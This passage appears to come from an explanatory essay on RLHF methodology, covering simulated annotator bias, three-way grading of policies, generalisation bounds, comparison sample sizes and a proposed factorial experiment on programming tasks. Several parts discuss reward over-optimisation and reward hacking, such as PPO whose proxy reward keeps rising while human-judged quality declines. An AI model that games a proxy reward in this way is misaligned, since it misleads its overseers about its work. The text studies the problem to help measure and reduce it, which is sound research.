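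GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did, so the usual agreement check would not have revealed the problem. But its judgements were more consistent than people's. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one judgement differed from the majority of three others from the same source, and found rates of 35% for people, 10% for GPT-4 and 43% for the noisy pool.

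However, random flips do not bring back target error, because they average out with enough labels. *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier paper on the information-bottleneck reward model, also flipped labels at random, mislabelling 25% of comparisons to represent disagreement between annotators. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) mislabelled 15%, which lowered the gold score of every algorithm it tested, though its own method still scored highest. These experiments show how algorithms perform with unreliable labels, but not with labels that consistently favour the wrong answer.

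To simulate target error, the labels must follow a different rule from the grades. For example, a developer could grade responses by the gold reward u but label them with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( k · [u(y₁) − u(y₂) + c · (L₁ − L₂)] )

where L is length in hundreds of words and c sets the strength of a bias towards long answers. With k = 1 and c = 0.5, a response that is one unit better but 300 words shorter wins only 38% of the time. At c = 0 the bias vanishes, so the developer can increase c gradually and observe when it starts to matter more than the number of labels or the choice of optimiser.

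Other kinds of human error need other changes. A developer could represent people who want different things by drawing labels from two gold models that reward different things, then grading by the average of their scores. They could represent people who cannot see everything by giving the labelling model only part of a passage and the grading model all of it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) built bias into one of three simulated annotators in a reinforcement learning task. One annotator scored actions fairly accurately, another consistently gave deceptive traps moderately favourable scores, and the third scored the traps erratically. The learning algorithm reduced rewards where the three disagreed. This can expose a bias held by one annotator, but not one that all three share equally, because their scores would then agree.

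A developer also needs human data to set the strength of each simulated bias. The developer could estimate c by comparing the choices of hurried and well-informed people on pairs that differ in length. Matching people's overall rate of agreement is not enough, because random noise and a shared bias can produce the same rate. The simulation will still contain only the biases that someone thought to include.

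Dubois and colleagues also had human judges evaluate the policies they trained on artificial labels. The starting model won 44% of comparisons with the reference model. After PPO, the win rate was 55% with human labels, 50% with GPT-4 labels and 43% with the noisy pool's labels. Changing the source of the labels therefore shifted the win rate by up to 12 percentage points with the same algorithm, though the runs stopped at slightly different stages of training. Human labels also had an advantage in this test because crowdworkers did the grading too, and both groups may have preferred longer answers.

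### Grading by three kinds of judge

Grading the same policy three times can reveal such shared preferences. First, the reward model predicts how often the policy's answers will beat the reference model's. New annotators then judge the answers under the same conditions as the original annotators. Another group judges them with more time, reference material and the results of any relevant tests.

Suppose the policy's win rate is 70% according to the reward model, 62% according to ordinary annotators and 54% according to informed annotators. The drop from 70% to 62% shows that the reward model overestimated how much ordinary annotators would like the answers, a sign of estimation error. The further drop to 54% suggests that ordinary annotators approved of answers that did not stand up to closer inspection, a sign of target error. These gaps complement the replacement tests because they measure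 how misleading each judgement is for one finished policy, not how much better a policy trained on the informed judgements would be.

The judges need to see outputs from several stages of training. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, ordinary PPO improved in human evaluation after 79 steps but declined severely by step 158, while its proxy reward kept rising. Testing at only one of these points would give a misleading impression of the algorithm.

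### Dividing a budget between prompts, responses and labels

Theory can suggest which measurements are worth paying for. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between a policy's measured score on a sample and its true score on all prompts, where both scores subtract the KL penalty. For n prompts, m responses to each and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

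(1 + 2βτ) · [ √( log(4/δ) / (2n) ) + √( log(4/δ) / (2nm) ) ] + √C · √E[Δ²] + clipping error

The first part is sampling error. The software clips extreme values of log(π/π_ref) at τ, and the clipping error is the resulting bias. The middle part is the reward model's typical error on its training distribution multiplied by the square root of the coverage coefficient C, as in the earlier argument for penalising poor coverage. Here, C also grows if the prompts differ from those in the preference data.

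Suppose β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 5%, and a developer can generate 40,000 responses. The sampling error is at most 0.044 with four responses to each of 10,000 prompts and at most 0.030 with one response to each of 40,000 prompts, so new prompts are more useful than extra responses to the same prompts. But if the reward model's typical error is 0.1 and C is 4, the middle part adds 0.2, and more prompts will not reduce it. The developer would have to improve the reward model or label responses closer to the current policy's.

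If processing a new prompt takes more compute than generating a response, the bound implies that it is better to sample several responses per prompt. The best number is about the ratio of prompt compute to response compute, raised to the power of 2/3, so a ratio of 8 gives four responses. This rule is meant for measuring a policy's score precisely and doesn't cover what works best for training. GRPO, for example, needs at least two responses per prompt because it trains the policy on the differences between them.

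A developer can't decide how to divide money between labels and optimisation from the bound alone. The number of labels doesn't appear explicitly in it, and E[Δ²] can't be measured with real people because that would require knowing the true rewards. Each part of the bound is also an upper limit, so the largest part may not correspond to the largest actual error. In a gold-reward simulation, researchers could measure E[Δ²] and C and check how close the limits are to the actual errors.

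*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* proves that the shortfall from having only n prompts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the shortfall from optimisation shrinks as T^(−1/4) over T steps of ordinary gradient ascent, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. With stochastic gradient ascent it shrinks as T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many. These are worst-case guarantees, and real training may be much faster. The proof assumes that the true reward is known and is a weighted sum of fixed features, so it leaves out human labels.

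### How many comparisons a result needs

Many of the differences in this field are only a few percentage points. To detect that one policy beats another 52% of the time rather than 50%, a developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.25 / (0.52 − 0.50)² = 4,900

comparisons. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The 0.25 is the variance of a single win or loss when the two are about equally likely. Because the difference is squared, a 55% win rate takes only about 780 comparisons, while a 51% win rate takes 19,600.

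The AlpacaFarm evaluation had 805 prompts, enough to reliably detect a win rate about 5 percentage points away from 50%. Judging them cost $242 per model, so 4,900 comparisons at the same price would cost about $1,500. Experts with time to check each answer would cost far more.

Interactions need larger samples. Suppose a developer measures four policies against a common reference, as in a two-by-two experiment, and wants to know whether one change adds 2 points more when the other is present. This takes about 19,600 comparisons for each policy, or 78,400 in total. Using the same prompts for all four policies reduces the number needed, because some of the variation between prompts cancels out. If the developer instead asks five people about each prompt, and their judgements have a correlation of 0.3, the experiment needs 2.2 times as many judgements as it would with a new prompt each time.

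Even a very large sample compares only two particular policies. If scores from repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two of those runs will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. Only more training runs can reduce this uncertainty. Choosing the best of many checkpoints on the test prompts adds another error. In the bound by Tang, Chen and He, choosing among 100 checkpoints increases the sampling error by about 40%, so the final test needs new prompts.

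### A factorial experiment

A full factorial experiment trains a policy for every combination of the factors, so it measures interactions as well as separate effects. Programming is a suitable task because hidden tests can show whether an answer is correct, while people judge it under ordinary conditions. The experiment should use problems that the model solves some of the time, because Gorbatovski and colleagues found that differences between algorithms appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

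The experiment could have four factors with two levels each:

| Factor | Basic version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Ten minutes and their own tests | Results of the full set of tests |
| Labels | 10,000 comparisons | 80,000 comparisons |
| Reward model | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Optimiser | GRPO | GRPO with gradient regularisation |

Both groups of judges would label the same pairs, and the researchers would add random flips to the better-informed labels until both sets were equally inconsistent. Every run would start from the same policy checkpoint. The four factors give 16 combinations, and trying six values of β and four learning rates for each takes 384 runs. The researchers would then use the hidden tests on a validation set to choose the settings for each combination. Three new runs of each combination with its chosen settings bring the total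 to 432.

The researchers would then grade every policy on 5,000 new problems. If pass rates are near 50%, that many problems would be enough to detect an average effect of about 1 percentage point for any factor and an interaction of about 2 points between any two, ignoring variation between training runs. They would also use each of the eight reward models to reweight a fixed pool of responses from the starting model, to show what each reward could achieve without training error.

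| Explanation | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| People reward the wrong answers | Full test results help with both optimisers, and 80,000 ordinary labels do not close the gap |
| The reward model learns too little | More labels or a larger reward model help with both groups of judges, and most of the benefit of full test results disappears |
| The optimiser uses the reward badly | Better optimisation helps even with the best reward model, and the reweighted pool beats the trained policies |
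| The stages depend on each other | The effect of one improvement changes substantially with the level of another |

If gradient regularisation helped only with ordinary judges, it would probably be limiting the damage from bad labels rather than correcting a general weakness of GRPO. If it helped nowhere, a different optimiser might still do better, and the reweighted pool would give some indication of how much better. If even the best combination improved every time the researchers lowered β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model would be part of the limit.

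The programming experiment cannot test how to combine the judgements of people who want different things, because the hidden tests apply the same standard to everyone. To test this, the researchers could repeat the experiment with requests for advice, compare two rules for pooling judgements in place of the reward model factor, and ask each participant how much they value the final answers.

Identifying the bottleneck requires comparing the cost of each improvement as well as the size of its effect. Suppose better-informed judges add 6 points for $200,000 and a better optimiser adds 2 points for $20,000. The judges add more in total, but the optimiser adds 10 points per $100,000, compared with 3 for the judges, so a developer with only $20,000 should improve the optimiser first. The experiment's other cells show how much the better-informed judges would add once the optimiser has been improved.
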